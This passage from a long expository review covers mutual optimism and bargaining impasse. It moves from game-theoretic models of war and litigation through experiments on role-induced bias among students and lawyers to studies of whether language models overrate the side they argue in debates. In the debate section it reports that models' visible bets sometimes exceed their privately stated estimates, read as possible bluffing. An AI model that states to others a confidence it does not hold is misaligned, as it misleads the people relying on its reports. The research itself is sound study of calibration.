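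p₁ + p₂ ≥ r₁ + r₂ + c₁ + c₂.

The two states' chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares, so the costs of war would have to be zero or less. War is costly, so no such circumstances can exist. The proof needs the states to have a common prior and the coming war to be common knowledge. The result still holds under some kinds of poor reasoning, including a tendency to ignore bad news. It can fail if the states start from different priors, because they would then average over the same circumstances with different weights.

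In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) reply that the result comes from a different assumption. In Fey and Ramsay's model, either state can impose a settlement with fixed terms, even if its opponent would rather fight. Suppose two equally strong states would each lose a quarter of the prize's value by fighting, so war is worth a quarter of the prize to each. If the settlement gives the first state four-fifths of the prize and the second one-fifth, the second prefers war, but the first can still impose the settlement. Peace then holds even when neither side is uncertain about anything, so the absence of war in the model is not evidence against mutual optimism.

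The disagreement is therefore over whether one side can secure peace on terms that the other considers worse than fighting. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff can drop the case, which the defendant will hardly resist, but the defendant cannot end it by offering less than the plaintiff will accept. Slantchev and Tarar's assumption that both sides must accept the terms therefore fits lawsuits better.

They also doubt that bargainers learn as easily as Alice and Bob do in the dice game. Only a player with a good roll wants to play, so agreeing to play reveals a good roll. But in a crisis, a weak state may also act as if it were ready to fight, because its opponent might give way.

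In Slantchev and Tarar's model, a state makes a final offer to an opponent that may be strong or weak, much like the firm facing customers with and without the damaging document. War occurs only when the state is confident that its opponent is weak but the opponent is strong. Slantchev and Tarar call this mutual optimism, though in a looser sense than Landes's or Shavell's. In their model, war requires the gap between the two sides' estimates of who would win to exceed the joint costs of war, as a share of the prize, multiplied by the chance the first state gives to facing a strong opponent. Because that chance is less than one, war can break out while a settlement range still exists.

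Fey and Ramsay object that the state learns its mistake when the opponent refuses, and would then improve its offer if the model allowed this. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if the opponent can have one of three levels of strength, a refusal may rule out only the weakest, leaving the state optimistic enough to make another low offer. In a later paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay maintain that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary for war nor always sufficient. Part of the disagreement is about whether optimism has to last until the fighting begins.

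### Starting from different beliefs

All of these models of rational war assume a common prior. Without one, the parties can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In the witness example, the customer changed its mind because it could infer from the firm's 75% what the firm's witness had said. If both sides had interviewed both witnesses, and the firm still said 70% while the customer said 30%, neither would learn anything from the other's number, and each would think the other was wrong.

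Yildiz defends this approach partly by arguing that many disputes depend on a single event, such as how a particular judge will rule, and that past frequencies are a poor guide to such events. Aumann himself recognised that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities, and that this might count against the common prior.

Vasserman and Yildiz find support in the survey of American lawyers by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues. The lawyers' confidence ranged from about 20% to 90%, but at most levels only about half achieved their goals. If the confident lawyers had just known more about their cases, they should have succeeded more often.

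Yasutora Watanabe estimated that plaintiffs in Florida malpractice cases from 1985 to 1999 initially put their chance of winning at 96% on average, that defendants put the plaintiffs' chance at 30%, and that the true frequency was about 50%. He inferred these beliefs by fitting a model of optimistic bargaining to the timing and terms of settlements, so the figures show the optimism needed to explain the data under his model and don't directly measure what the litigants thought.

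### Optimism about bargaining power need not cause delay

Two players can agree early even if both stay optimistic. Yildiz showed this in 2003 for a game in which they split a shrinking dollar and chance decides who makes each offer. Suppose the dollar loses 10% of its value each round, and each player thinks they have a 60% chance of making each offer. In the last round, whoever makes the offer can take everything, because both get nothing if the other player refuses. Each player therefore expects 60 cents from the last round, so their expectations add up to $1.20.

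One round earlier, that prospect is worth $1.08, which is more than the dollar they have to divide, so they wait. Two rounds before the end, it is worth 97 cents, and they can settle. Whoever makes the offer at that point can gain only the remaining 3 cents, so optimism about making it adds almost nothing to what the players expect. The same reasoning applies to earlier rounds, so if the deadline is far enough away, they settle in the first round, even though both remain as optimistic as ever.

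Yildiz's theorem generalises the example. If the players are sure to stay optimistic for long enough and do not learn from experience, they agree immediately. But when a deadline is near, so much depends on who makes the last offer that both players may know from the outset that they will wait until the final round. In extreme cases, waiting loses them almost half of the dollar. In *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, Ortner (2012) found that optimism can also cause wasteful delay when the amount to be divided changes at random, but that the waste disappears if the players can make offers often enough.

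### Waiting to persuade

Delay becomes more likely if the parties expect to learn. An optimist expects new evidence to prove it right and persuade the other side. Two optimists can both reject a fair division today because each thinks the other will soon accept less. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) develops this idea in a version of the dollar game where the players revise their beliefs as they see who gets to make the offers.

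For example, if each player starts out 80% sure that it will make any given offer, and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier rounds, their optimism starts at 60 percentage points (80 + 80 − 100). It falls by more than 5 points in the first round and more slowly after that, because each new observation changes their beliefs less. If the dollar shrinks by 1% with each round of waiting, Yildiz's formulas imply that the players settle after 6 to 14 rounds, when 6% to 13% of the dollar has been lost.

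The players settle because the other side's beliefs are now changing too slowly to justify waiting longer. They still disagree when they make the deal, with optimism between 25 and 38 points. Yildiz calculates that this kind of delay can waste about 17% of what they are dividing.

### Evidence, deadlines and the courthouse steps

Vasserman and Yildiz apply the idea to lawsuits. In their model, the plaintiff and the defendant disagree about the plaintiff's chance of winning, and both know how far apart they are. Each side pays its own legal costs while the case stays open, and more if it goes to trial on a fixed date. The plaintiff can drop the case. At any moment before the trial, decisive evidence, such as an internal memo or a surveillance tape, may turn up and reveal how the judge will rule.

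Once the evidence appears, the parties have nothing left to disagree about and settle immediately. The defendant pays the plaintiff S, a sum close to the full stake, if the evidence favours the plaintiff, and nothing if it favours the defendant.

Before it appears, they have to decide whether to wait. Let h be the chance that the evidence arrives in the next week. The plaintiff thinks that waiting a week gives it a chance of h × p of receiving S, while the defendant thinks the chance of having to pay S is only h × q. The difference is what the two sides together think they gain by waiting, and they delay when it exceeds their joint legal costs for the week, w:

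h × (p − q) × S > w.

Suppose each side in the invented lawsuit spends $200 a week and the evidence has a 2% chance of arriving in any week. With equal bargaining power, S is $100,000. The parties then wait if the probability gap is more than 20 percentage points (400/2,000). On the day of the trial, the original threshold of 30 points applies.

| Probability gap | What happens if no evidence arrives |
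|---|---|
| Up to 20 points | They settle immediately |
| Between 20 and 30 points | They wait and settle just before the trial |
| More than 30 points | They go to trial |

If the firm puts its chance at 75% and the customer puts it at 50%, they could settle today for any sum between $60,000 and $65,000. But between them they expect to gain $500 by waiting a week, which costs them only $400, so they wait. With the trial a year away, they will spend about $13,000 on average before they settle. An outsider would regard all of that spending as wasted, because the evidence would change who gets the money but not how much there is to share.

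The middle row applies only if evidence is fairly likely and delay is fairly cheap. If weekly costs rose to $600, the threshold for waiting would reach 30 points, and the parties would either settle immediately or go to trial.

Bargaining power also affects when the two sides settle. If the firm made three-quarters of the offers, it could capture some of the legal costs that the customer saves by settling early. Favourable evidence would then be worth more to the firm the earlier it arrived, so waiting would be more attractive when the trial is far off. With a gap of 18 points, the two sides would settle about 36 weeks before the trial, whether it was originally one year away or five. If the defendant has the stronger bargaining position instead, a distant trial date encourages immediate settlement.

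The model predicts many settlements at the start, fewer in the middle and a burst at the end. Vasserman and Yildiz cite a study of civil cases in Arizona in which 70% settled within 30 days of the trial date and 13% on the date itself. This fits the predicted burst at the end but does not show that optimism caused the delays, since some models of private information predict the same pattern. Vasserman and Yildiz also suggest that courts should schedule discovery, the stage at which the parties must exchange evidence, early in a case. If it comes late, optimists have a reason to hold out until then.

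The gap stays constant in this model because the evidence is equally likely to arrive whichever side it favours, so neither side learns anything from its absence. If only proof of the defendant's liability could turn up, each week without it would make liability seem less likely. Both sides would lower their estimates, and the gap would eventually shrink.

### How optimism can pay

In *The Success and Survival of Cautious Optimism*, Bar-Gill (2002) argues that moderate optimism can survive experience because it wins better settlements, even though optimists go to trial too often.

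Suppose the firm's true chance of winning is 50% and both sides know it. The firm will accept as little as $35,000, the customer will pay up to $65,000, and they settle at the midpoint, $50,000. If the firm's lawyer sincerely believes the chance is 60%, the firm's minimum rises to $45,000 and the settlement to $55,000, so the firm gains $5,000 from the error. But if the lawyer's estimate rises above 80%, the firm's minimum exceeds what the customer will pay, and the case goes to trial, where the firm nets only $35,000 on average.

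The best amount of optimism therefore depends on how optimistic the other side is. If every lawyer overrates their own side by 15 points, the estimates are 65% and 35%, and $50,000 is the only settlement both sides would accept. A more optimistic lawyer would end up in court, and a less optimistic one would settle on worse terms, so neither would do better. Bar-Gill suggests that lawyers whose optimism is unprofitable lose business, while successful ones pass their outlook on to the juniors they train.

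By the same arithmetic, the English rule would support less optimism, about 11.5 points a side, because the settlement range disappears sooner as optimism rises. Bar-Gill concludes that the American rule's advantage in promoting settlements is smaller than it looks, because the rule also encourages lawyers to be more optimistic.

The argument depends on the other side responding to the optimist's tougher position. In the model by Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov, where neither party notices the other's bias, a biased plaintiff does worse. The lawyers in Bar-Gill's model must also be unaware of their own bias, or they would correct it. He offers a theory of how optimism could persist but no data showing that the legal profession selects for it.

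### How quickly the estimates must converge

Mutual optimism causes an impasse only if the negotiators, human or AI, start with estimates that are far enough apart and the talks end before the gap falls below the threshold. The speed of learning therefore matters as much as the size of the initial disagreement.

Two AI negotiators might finish their talks in minutes, with no chance of a new witness or document appearing. In Watanabe's model, litigants who cannot learn anything new either settle on the first day or go to court, and the AI negotiators might do the same. Only their own arguments, offers and refusals could bring their estimates together. An agent acting for the customer might reasonably dismiss the firm's confidence as a bargaining tactic. The gap could even widen as they talk, since language models sometimes grow more confident during a debate.

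## Do people overrate their own case, and does that cause impasse?

Laboratory experiments can record the expectations that court records leave out. In the early 1990s, the economists George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and Colin Camerer and the legal scholar Samuel Issacharoff wrote up a small lawsuit for students to argue, and other researchers have reused it ever since. The first results appeared in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1993).

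### One accident, two roles

A motorcyclist named Jones sues a driver named Johnson for $100,000 after Johnson's car hits him from behind. The collision happened in a split second at an intersection with poor sight lines, and no witness saw it. Johnson admits to drinking earlier in the day, but the evidence conflicts on whether he was impaired. Jones may have been careless too, and under Texas law he gets nothing if he was more at fault than Johnson. His claim for pain and suffering looks large given the medical evidence. The team adapted the case from a real one and chose it because they expected people to favour their own side most when the facts are ambiguous.

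Stark and Milyavsky (2019) describe the experiment in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*. The experimenters randomly assigned 80 undergraduates and 80 law students to play Jones or Johnson and gave everyone the same file. Before bargaining, the students guessed what a Texas judge had awarded Jones and said what settlement would be fair from the viewpoint of a neutral third party. The $30,560 award was actually set by an expert in civil litigation. A guess within $5,000 of it earned a $1 bonus, which gave the students a small reason to forecast honestly instead of stating a bargaining position.

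On average, students playing Jones predicted an award $14,527 higher than students playing Johnson did, and named a fair settlement $17,709 higher. The gap in predictions is almost half of the actual award. It is the dollar equivalent of the probability gap multiplied by the stake.

We can detect a bias this way without knowing the right answer. Spamann (2019) points out in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that a case has only one true set of odds. If people randomly assigned to opposite sides make systematically different predictions, at least one group must be wrong. Private information cannot explain the difference, since both sides had the same file.

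The students then had half an hour to settle. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture notes (Autor, 2006), gives the rules for a later version of the experiment. The defendant starts with $10 in real money, and every $10,000 in the case is worth $1. The two sides submit bids at the same time every five minutes. If the bids overlap, the case settles at the midpoint. If they don't, each side pays $5,000 in legal fees and the talks go on. If the pair has not settled by the sixth bid, the judge's award applies and each side pays $25,000 in fees.

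In the 1993 experiment, pairs with larger gaps in their predictions took longer to settle and were more likely to reach an impasse. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, later ran the case with 98 business students and reported how large the difference was. The 39 pairs that settled had an average prediction gap of $6,562, while the 10 pairs that failed had an average gap of $41,800. (About half the pairs had first listed the weaknesses in their own case, so the figures mix two conditions.)

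The size of the fees makes these gaps more puzzling. A pair that settles at the first bid avoids all fees, which total $50,000 if the case goes to the judge. At that bid, some payment therefore suits both sides unless their predictions differ by more than $50,000. The saving from settling falls by $10,000 with each failed bid, so by the sixth bid the fees are the same with or without a deal.

By this arithmetic, a pair $41,800 apart could have settled at the first bid but not at any later one. Optimism about the judge explains why such a pair would not settle later, but something else must have kept it from settling at the first bid. Each side may have expected the other to give way, or may have refused a payment it considered unfair.

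### Learning the role before or after reading the file

The link between large gaps and impasse did not prove that one caused the other. A combative temperament might lead a student both to predict a large award and to bargain stubbornly, without the prediction itself affecting the bargaining.

The team addressed this problem in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock et al., 1995) by varying when participants learned their roles. Everyone read the same file, but some learned their role before reading it, while others learned it only after they had read the file, predicted the award and named a fair settlement. Both groups knew their roles by the time they bargained. Autor explains that the design rests on the idea that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made.

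| When participants learned their role | Average prediction gap | Pairs that did not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the file | $18,555 | 28% |
| After reading the file | $6,936 | 6% |

The gap in the second row can only be due to chance, because those participants had no side when they made their predictions. Chance can also produce large gaps in individual pairs, much as honest errors do in Priest and Klein's model, so a few impasses in that group are not surprising.

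This design supports a causal claim because random assignment spread combative people evenly across the two groups, which also had the same file, fees, deadline and judge's award. Reading the file in a role must therefore have made impasse more than four times as common.

But reading in a role could have made people more optimistic about the judge, changed their view of what is fair, attached them more firmly to their side, or done several of these at once. Autor notes that when people learned their role no longer seemed to affect settlement once the analysis controlled for differences in the parties' perceptions, which suggests that the timing affected settlement by changing those perceptions. This evidence is weaker than the main result, though, because the experimenters randomly assigned the timing but not the perceptions.

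### How the same file leads to different forecasts

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this research, concludes that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. Participants in the 1993 experiment remembered more arguments for their own side than for the other, and thought a judge would find their own arguments stronger. In the 1995 version, participants rated 16 arguments, eight for each side, from 0 to 10 by how much importance they thought a judge would give them.

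The participants gave these ratings after bargaining, so some of them may have been defending arguments they had just made. Still, the pattern fits older research that involved no negotiation. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1954 study by Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril, who asked Princeton and Dartmouth students to watch a rough football game between their schools and count the infractions. Each school's students counted fewer infractions by their own team than the other school's students did.

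Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias", which suggests that people believe what they would like to be true. He does so because earlier work by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner found that the distortion persists after people give up the role and have no further reason to favour it. On this view, someone who reads a file as the plaintiff's representative builds a coherent story around the plaintiff's evidence and then has trouble seeing the case any other way. If so, reading the file from one side is enough to produce the bias, even without a personal stake in the outcome.

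### How well the findings hold up

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who learned their role before reading again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis of the new data found a model with no effect more credible than the original finding. Hippel and Hoeppner attribute this result to the smaller effect size in their more tightly controlled setting and still count the replication as a success.

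That verdict seems generous. The direction of the effect and the proposed mechanism both held up, with the self-serving weighing of legal arguments accounting for the entire drop in settlements. But the original difference between 28% and 6% is not a reliable guide to how often bias causes an impasse.

Stark and Milyavsky tested for the bias without any bargaining. They gave an updated version of the accident case to 468 students at 12 American law schools and asked each to act as a lawyer for one side. They raised all the sums by half to allow for inflation, which made the judge's award $45,840. The comparison below covers only the 232 students who did not take part in an exercise meant to reduce the bias. The effect size is the gap divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

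| | Loewenstein and colleagues | Stark and Milyavsky |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in predicted award | $14,527 | $8,172 |
| As a share of the judge's award | 48% | 18% |
| Effect size | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Gap in fair settlement | $17,709 | $16,351 |
| As a share of the judge's award | 58% | 36% |
| Effect size | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The bias about fairness was nearly as strong as before, relative to the spread of answers. The bias in predictions was about half as strong and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

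Several changes to the design might explain the difference. The new participants acted as lawyers instead of parties, were taught some Texas law, and could win up to $100 for an accurate prediction. Stark and Milyavsky also reworded the fairness question, asking students what they personally considered fair. The original participants were asked for a neutral third party's view, which is close to asking for a second forecast. The students also worked online without supervision, which probably added noise.

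Bias also varied between people. Stark and Milyavsky measured each student's "need for cognitive closure", a preference for a definite answer over ambiguity. Students with a stronger need for closure showed more bias overall. In the full sample, bias in the predictions was statistically detectable only among the 14% of students who scored highest on this measure. The gap between two negotiators could therefore be much larger or smaller than the average.

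### Mistaken forecasts or unfair offers

Of the two kinds of bias, only bias in predicting the judge's award is mutual optimism. A plaintiff who expects $35,000 from the judge but thinks $45,000 is fair may turn down $40,000, even with heavy fees ahead. That plaintiff is knowingly giving up money to avoid a settlement it considers unfair.

People can disagree about fairness even when there is no verdict to predict. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1979 study by David Messick and Keith Sentis in which participants said how much someone should get for ten hours of work if another person got $25 for seven. Those who imagined that they had worked the ten hours themselves said $35.24 on average, compared with $30.29 for those who imagined that the other person had.

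Similar disagreements affect bargaining. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had participants negotiate under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money, and found that each side's idea of a fair outcome was biased in its own favour. In an experiment by Gächter and Riedl, what people felt entitled to influenced their opening offers and concessions, how long they bargained, and whether they agreed. Loewenstein told Scientific American, in *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, that people will often accept a loss to avoid a payoff they see as unfair.

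Loewenstein and colleagues similarly concluded that participants in the accident case seemed to care more about getting a settlement they considered fair than about maximising their expected payoff. This would help explain why pairs failed to agree at the first bid even though, by their own forecasts, nearly all of them could have saved money by doing so.

The 1995 experiment cannot show whether optimistic forecasts or biased fairness judgements caused impasse, because learning the role early could distort both. It supports the broader claim that a biased reading of the evidence causes impasse, rather than the specific claim that mutual optimism does. To isolate optimism, an experimenter would have to change what the parties expect from the judge without changing what they consider a fair settlement.

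### Teachers' unions and school boards

The best-known field study is about judgments of fairness more than forecasts. When teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania negotiate salaries, both sides point to what comparable districts pay. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) suspected that each side picks comparisons that favor its own position. They sent a survey to the union and school board presidents in all of the state's roughly 500 districts, asking which other districts they considered comparable.

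The average salary in the districts that unions named was $27,633, against $26,922 in those that school boards named. The $711 difference was a sizeable part of what the two sides were negotiating over, since annual raises at the time averaged less than 5%. Strikes were also more common where the lists differed more. If the average salary on the union's list was at least $1,000 higher than on the board's, a strike was about 49% more likely than if the two averages were the same.

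These were experienced negotiators with real salaries at stake, which answers two common complaints about student experiments. But the researchers could not assign the lists at random. Autor points out that the answers may have been strategic, and that a third factor may explain both the lists and the strikes. For example, a union preparing to strike has good reason to name well-paid districts, and years of hostility could produce both one-sided lists and strikes.

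### When the two sides' chances must add up to 100%

Final-offer arbitration allows a more direct test of forecasts. Each side submits a final offer, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. The two sides' true chances of winning therefore add up to 100% in every dispute. Across a large group of negotiators from both sides, the average chance must be 50%, whatever the arbitrator thinks of any particular case.

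Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman used this fact in laboratory studies of labour negotiations in the early 1980s. They asked negotiators how likely the arbitrator was to choose their offer, and the average answer was well above 50%. Every dispute has exactly one winner, so accurate answers would average 50% whichever disputes were chosen. Private information could not justify the higher average, because if a negotiator with a strong case can reasonably say 80%, the opponent's correct figure is 20%.

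In another experiment, published in 1985, Neale and Bazerman found that overconfident negotiators made fewer concessions and did worse than negotiators with a realistic view of their chances. This result links overconfidence more closely to impasse. Final-offer arbitration is supposed to make both sides moderate their offers for fear of losing, but a negotiator who is sure the arbitrator will choose its offer has little reason to concede.

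### Do lawyers know better?

Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience removes the bias, though a student who has spent an hour with an invented client may not behave like a trial lawyer. Lawyers would first have to notice the bias, which would mean going to trial repeatedly and getting worse results than they expected. Even then, they might conclude that the judges were unfair. Landeo's review of the experimental literature also reports that the bias generally persists with experience.

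Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues surveyed 481 American lawyers. In 44% of the cases, the result was worse than the minimum goal the lawyer had set. More experienced lawyers were no better calibrated than less experienced ones.

These figures are hard to interpret. Stark and Milyavsky observe that nobody asked the lawyers what their minimum goal represented. It could have been a forecast, an idea of a fair result or a mixture of the two. Lawyers also choose whom they work for, as Spamann notes. Someone who already thinks injured patients usually deserve to win may go into practice representing them, so the belief could come before the role. A survey of only one lawyer per case also cannot measure the probability gap.

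Law schools can avoid the problem of choice by assigning sides at random. Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin surveyed students at four schools after a moot court competition, which is a mock appeal. The typical student had prepared for more than 30 hours. Students on each side thought, on average, that the law favoured their client.

Spamann found that much less preparation is enough to bias people's predictions. In six semesters of a course on business law, 391 students took part in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading, each as a judge or as a lawyer for one side. In most semesters, they received their roles and a short summary of the case no more than about 40 minutes before making their predictions. Students arguing for the government were 30 percentage points more likely to predict that it would win than students arguing for the defendant were, with a margin of error of 11 points.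 The judges' predictions fell in between. One class received its materials five days in advance and showed about the same amount of bias.

Spamann counted which side the students thought would win, so a 30-point difference in these predictions is not a 30-point gap in estimated probability. A student whose estimate moves from 48% to 52% switches answers. If most students thought the case was close, a small shift in their beliefs could have produced the whole difference. The experiment shows that randomly assigning people a side quickly changes their forecasts, but not that it changes them enough to eliminate a settlement range.

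Another common objection is that the stakes were small. In the accident experiments, a legal fee of $5,000 cost a student 50 cents, and an accurate prediction earned a dollar. Babcock and colleagues report similar results when students bargained for points towards their course grade. Engel and Glöckner offered participants 100 euros for correctly predicting a court's ruling in a simulated criminal case, and the bias did not shrink. These incentives are still tiny compared with those in a real lawsuit, but the results suggest that the bias was not just carelessness, since people who could predict better by trying harder should have done so for 100 euros.

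### Offers that litigants should have taken

Researchers can also look for optimism by comparing rejected offers with the eventual outcomes. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) does this for 2,054 California civil cases that went to trial or arbitration between 2002 and 2005. About a fifth of the state's litigation lawyers had worked on at least one of them. The paper counts it as a plaintiff's error if the award was no higher than the defendant's last offer, and as a defendant's error if the award was at least as high as the plaintiff's last demand. Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud had earlier studied two samples of cases in a similar way, and Jeffrey Rachlinski had studied a third.

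| Study | Cases | Plaintiff erred | Defendant erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and Syverud, 1985–86 | 529 | 61% | 25% |
| Gross and Syverud, 1990–91 | 359 | 65% | 26% |
| Rachlinski | 656 | 56% | 23% |
| Kiser and colleagues | 2,054 | 61% | 24% |

In about 85% of the cases that Kiser and colleagues studied, one side would have done at least as well by accepting the other's last proposal. Stark and Milyavsky report that neither a lawyer's years of experience nor the rank of the lawyer's law school affected the error rate.

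However, high error rates do not prove that anyone was too optimistic. In the invented lawsuit, suppose the customer offers $45,000 and the firm demands $55,000. If the firm wins $100,000 at trial, the customer has made an error, and if the firm gets nothing, the firm has. Either way, one of them is wrong in hindsight. Where verdicts are close to all-or-nothing, the error rate would therefore be near 100% even if both sides always knew the exact odds.

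The higher rate for plaintiffs doesn't show that they are the more optimistic side either. Ignoring legal fees, a plaintiff with a one-in-four chance of winning $1 million would be right to refuse $200,000, but would still regret it three times out of four.

In the California cases, plaintiffs who erred by refusing to settle lost an average of $43,100, while defendants who did so lost $1,140,000. Averaged over all the cases, the losses were about $26,000 for plaintiffs and $274,000 for defendants. A defendant's loss is the amount by which the award exceeded the plaintiff's demand, so plaintiffs gained at least $247,000 a case on average by turning down the last offer, before their own legal costs. A few very large verdicts may account for much of that gain, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that plaintiffs were generally too optimistic.

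The defendants seem to be the side that misjudged. Their mistakes alone could have caused the trials, because the two sides' probability estimates can diverge when only one side is wrong. But Rachlinski, whose data showed the same imbalance, attributed it to defendants' preference for risk, the idea behind Hylton's model. The record would look the same whether a defendant underestimated the plaintiff's case or knew the true odds and preferred to gamble.

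Kiser and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to cases that settle, because they could study only disputes in which talks had failed. As in Priest and Klein's model, this selection can make honest errors look like bias. To tell the two apart in real lawsuits, researchers would need forecasts from both sides, collected before talks began and covering the many disputes that later settle.

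## Do language models overrate the side they are given?

Researchers can test a language model for side-taking more strictly than they can test a person. The accident experiments had to compare one group of students with another, but a single model can read the same file once for the firm and once for the customer, so only its role changes. If its estimates of the firm's chances are consistently lower when it acts for the customer, the role must be the cause.

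Most available evidence comes from experiments that differ from this design. Some assign the model a side but ask it to bet on its own performance, and others ask for forecasts without assigning a side.

### Debates that both sides expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged debates among ten language models on six policy motions, such as whether the G20 countries should join a single carbon market. In each debate, one model proposed the motion and the other opposed it. Each wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, it privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning and explained the bet. It could read all speeches from earlier rounds, but not its opponent's speech from the current round.

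Each contest has exactly one winner, as in final-offer arbitration, so accurate bets would average 50% across all debaters. The probability gap between two debaters is the sum of their bets minus 100%.

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. Different models debated each other in the first condition. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally able.

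| Condition | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Average gap at the close | Both sides above 75% at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 67 points | 61.7% of debates |
| Copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 50 points | 35.0% |
| Copies, with the odds stated as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 14 points | None |
| Copies that see each other's bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 48 points | 33.3% |

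A model that knows little about its opponent might have some reason to expect a weaker one. Models facing copies of themselves have no such reason, yet their average bet started at 64.1% and rose to 75.2%. If these bets were forecasts of the verdict in the invented lawsuit, the average gap between the two sides would start at 28 points, just below the 30 that send the case to trial, and end far above that threshold.

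Confidence differed widely between models. When models debated copies of themselves, their average opening bets ranged from 43% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 77% for a small DeepSeek model. Against other models, Gemma 3 27B's bets rose from 68% to 88% over the three rounds, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's hardly changed. Prasad and Nguyen found no link between overconfidence and a model's size, benchmark scores or use of step-by-step reasoning, although a sample of ten models would reveal only a strong one.

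For comparison, American college debaters in one study put their chance of winning at 65% on average. Their answers varied much more than the models' did, which suggests that the students paid more attention to the particular debate.

The experiments used models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet between February and May 2025. The exact percentages may not carry over to newer models.

### Copies without a common prior

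Two copies of a model have had the same training, so they might be expected to share a common prior. They also had nearly the same information in these debates, since by the closing round each copy had read all four earlier speeches and lacked only the one its opponent was writing. If the copies had revised their estimates as Aumann's theorem requires, their two bets should have moved towards a total of 100. Instead, the average amount by which the total exceeded 100 grew from 28 points to 50. Private information cannot explain this excess, because accurate bets would average 50% even if each copy knew something the other didn't.

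The condition with visible bets comes closest to Aumann's assumption that each side knows the other's estimate. Making bets visible made almost no difference. The average closing bet was 74.2%, compared with 75.2% when bets were private. One reason may be that a visible bet can be a bluff, so a copy that suspects bluffing has grounds to ignore its opponent's bet. When a model's private explanation contained a number, its visible bet was higher than that number 15.7% of the time.

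It is also unclear what the models read in this condition. Prasad and Nguyen say the prompt only implied the even odds, but the prompt in their appendix states the 50% figure outright. If the models did see that prompt, stating the odds had much less effect when the bets were visible.

Telling the models the odds worked better when the bets were private. Their opening bets averaged exactly 50%, but this is weak evidence of good judgment because they had just read that number. Individual models still differed, with Gemini 2.0 Flash averaging 36% and GPT-4o-mini 57%. After the rebuttals, the overall average rose to 55.8%, although speeches could not raise the average chance of winning. The further rise to 57.1% was small enough that it could be due to chance.

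The stated odds may have been wrong for individual debates. A panel of AI judges awarded 72% of the debates between different models to the side opposing the motion. If opposing was easier, the copy opposing the motion could reasonably bet more than 50%, but the copy proposing it should have bet less than 50% by the same amount.

The role might act like a different prior, so that each copy starts out favouring its side. Or a copy might judge its own speech without sufficiently considering how good the other copy's will be. A further test by Prasad and Nguyen fits the second explanation. They told models that they faced a highly skilled debater, when the opponent was another copy. The average opening bet was 63.9%, almost the same as against an opponent described as equally able.

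They also prompted each model to consider why its opponent could win. This limited the rise in average confidence to 3 points, from 67% to 70%, but confidence started high, so the average gap at the end was still about 40 points.

### Betting on a speech and forecasting a verdict

A debater's bet is partly a judgement of its own speeches. The models bet immediately after writing a speech for their side, and the rebuttal instructions required a passage headed "Why We Win". A model that has just explained why it will win may give a high number simply because it is consistent with that text. In the accident experiments, by contrast, students made their predictions after reading a file and before arguing with anyone. Lawyers can also become more confident by arguing their side, but an agent that reads a case file and estimates the odds before writing anything might be less affected.

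The debates also had no reliable verdict. The six AI judges were unanimous in only 38% of cases, and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical debates. Prasad and Nguyen therefore relied on the fact that the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. This showed that the bets were too high overall, but not which side was wrong in a particular debate.

The word "bet" adds some ambiguity. The instructions encouraged models to think of their bets as dollar amounts, but the researchers interpreted them as probabilities. The two can differ because a risk-neutral bettor who is offered even odds and believes the chance of winning is 60% should stake everything, not 60%.

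The models might also give high numbers by default. Prasad and Nguyen note that the average opening bet of 73% is close to the roughly 70% that people tend to mean by "probably". Models trained on human preferences also often give ratings of 7 out of 10. If a model answers "about 70%" whenever it is asked whether something will happen, two copies will both appear to expect to win even if neither favours its side. The debates cannot rule this out, because the researchers asked each debater only about its own chance of winning and not about its opponent's.

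### Asking about success and failure separately

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models from eight companies 60 short scenarios with uncertain outcomes. In one, a student preparing for an exam has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. The researchers asked for the chance that the student passes and, separately, for the chance that the student does not. They told the models to answer as outside observers, so the models had no side to favour.

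The two answers should add up to 100. Cho and Koshiyama call the deviation Skew:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

Suppose both sides in the invented lawsuit consult the same model. The firm asks how likely it is to win and takes the answer, P(success), as its estimate p. The customer asks how likely the firm is to fail and infers that the firm's chance of winning, q, is 100 − P(failure). The gap between their estimates, p − q, then equals the model's Skew for that question.

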